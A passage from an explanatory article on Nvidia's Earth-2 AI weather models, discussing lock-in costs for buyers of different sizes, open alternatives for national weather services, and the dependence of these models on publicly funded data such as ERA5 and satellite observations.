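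How much this matters depends on the size of the buyer. Suppose a competitor's chips are 20 per cent cheaper, but adapting the software would take five engineers a year and cost $1 million. A service with 137 GPUs would save about $1.1 million by switching, barely enough to cover that work. A cloud company with 10,000 GPUs would save $80 million. Nvidia can therefore keep small weather services more easily than its largest customers, although each small service is worth far less to it.

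Defenders of Earth-2 can argue that its free tools restrict users less than a commercial forecasting product would. Earth2Studio also runs other developers' models, and users may adapt the code for other chips. A service could keep its data and replace Atlas with another model, since most global models are trained on ERA5 and predict similar variables.

Governments have other choices too. Germany's weather service is developing its own AI models and opened an AI centre in Offenbach in August 2025, heise online reports. ECMWF and several national services share the cost of Anemoi. These projects may well run on Nvidia GPUs, but public agencies make the decisions about the models and software. A country with few programmers may have to choose between depending on Nvidia's tools, which it can at least inspect and copy, and depending on another country's forecasts.

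### Who pays for the data

Nvidia trained all the Earth-2 weather models on data that governments paid for, including ERA5, satellite and radar images, and the output of regional physics models. Nvidia's training costs are tiny compared with the cost of launching satellites and maintaining radars for forty years.

Publishing the models weakens the reasonable objection that taxpayers bear most of the cost while a chip company gets the sales. ERA5 remains available to everyone however many companies use it, and agencies release such data for others to build on. Taiwan's weather service helped to develop CorrDiff, researchers from NOAA worked on HealDA and StormScope, and other weather services can run the models for free. Agencies get less back from a company that trains on the same public data and sells only the forecasts.

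This exchange works only while governments keep paying for their part. If AI makes forecasting look cheap, finance ministries may be tempted to cut the physics models and observing networks that support it. Without a physics-based analysis, weather services could start Atlas from HealDA, but they would lose up to a day of useful forecast compared with the IFS ENS. They would also have no successor to ERA5 to train on as the climate changes and new instruments replace old ones.

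AI developers are trying to reduce their dependence on physics models by training models directly on observations, as Microsoft does with ObsCast and ECMWF with AIFS-DOP. If these methods succeed, agencies may need to spend less on physics-based data assimilation. Observations would matter even more, because they would be the model's only source of information about the current state of the atmosphere. Companies already sell some observations, including the radio occultation data used to test FuXiWeather2, but HealDA's main inputs, microwave soundings, come from satellites that governments built and operate.
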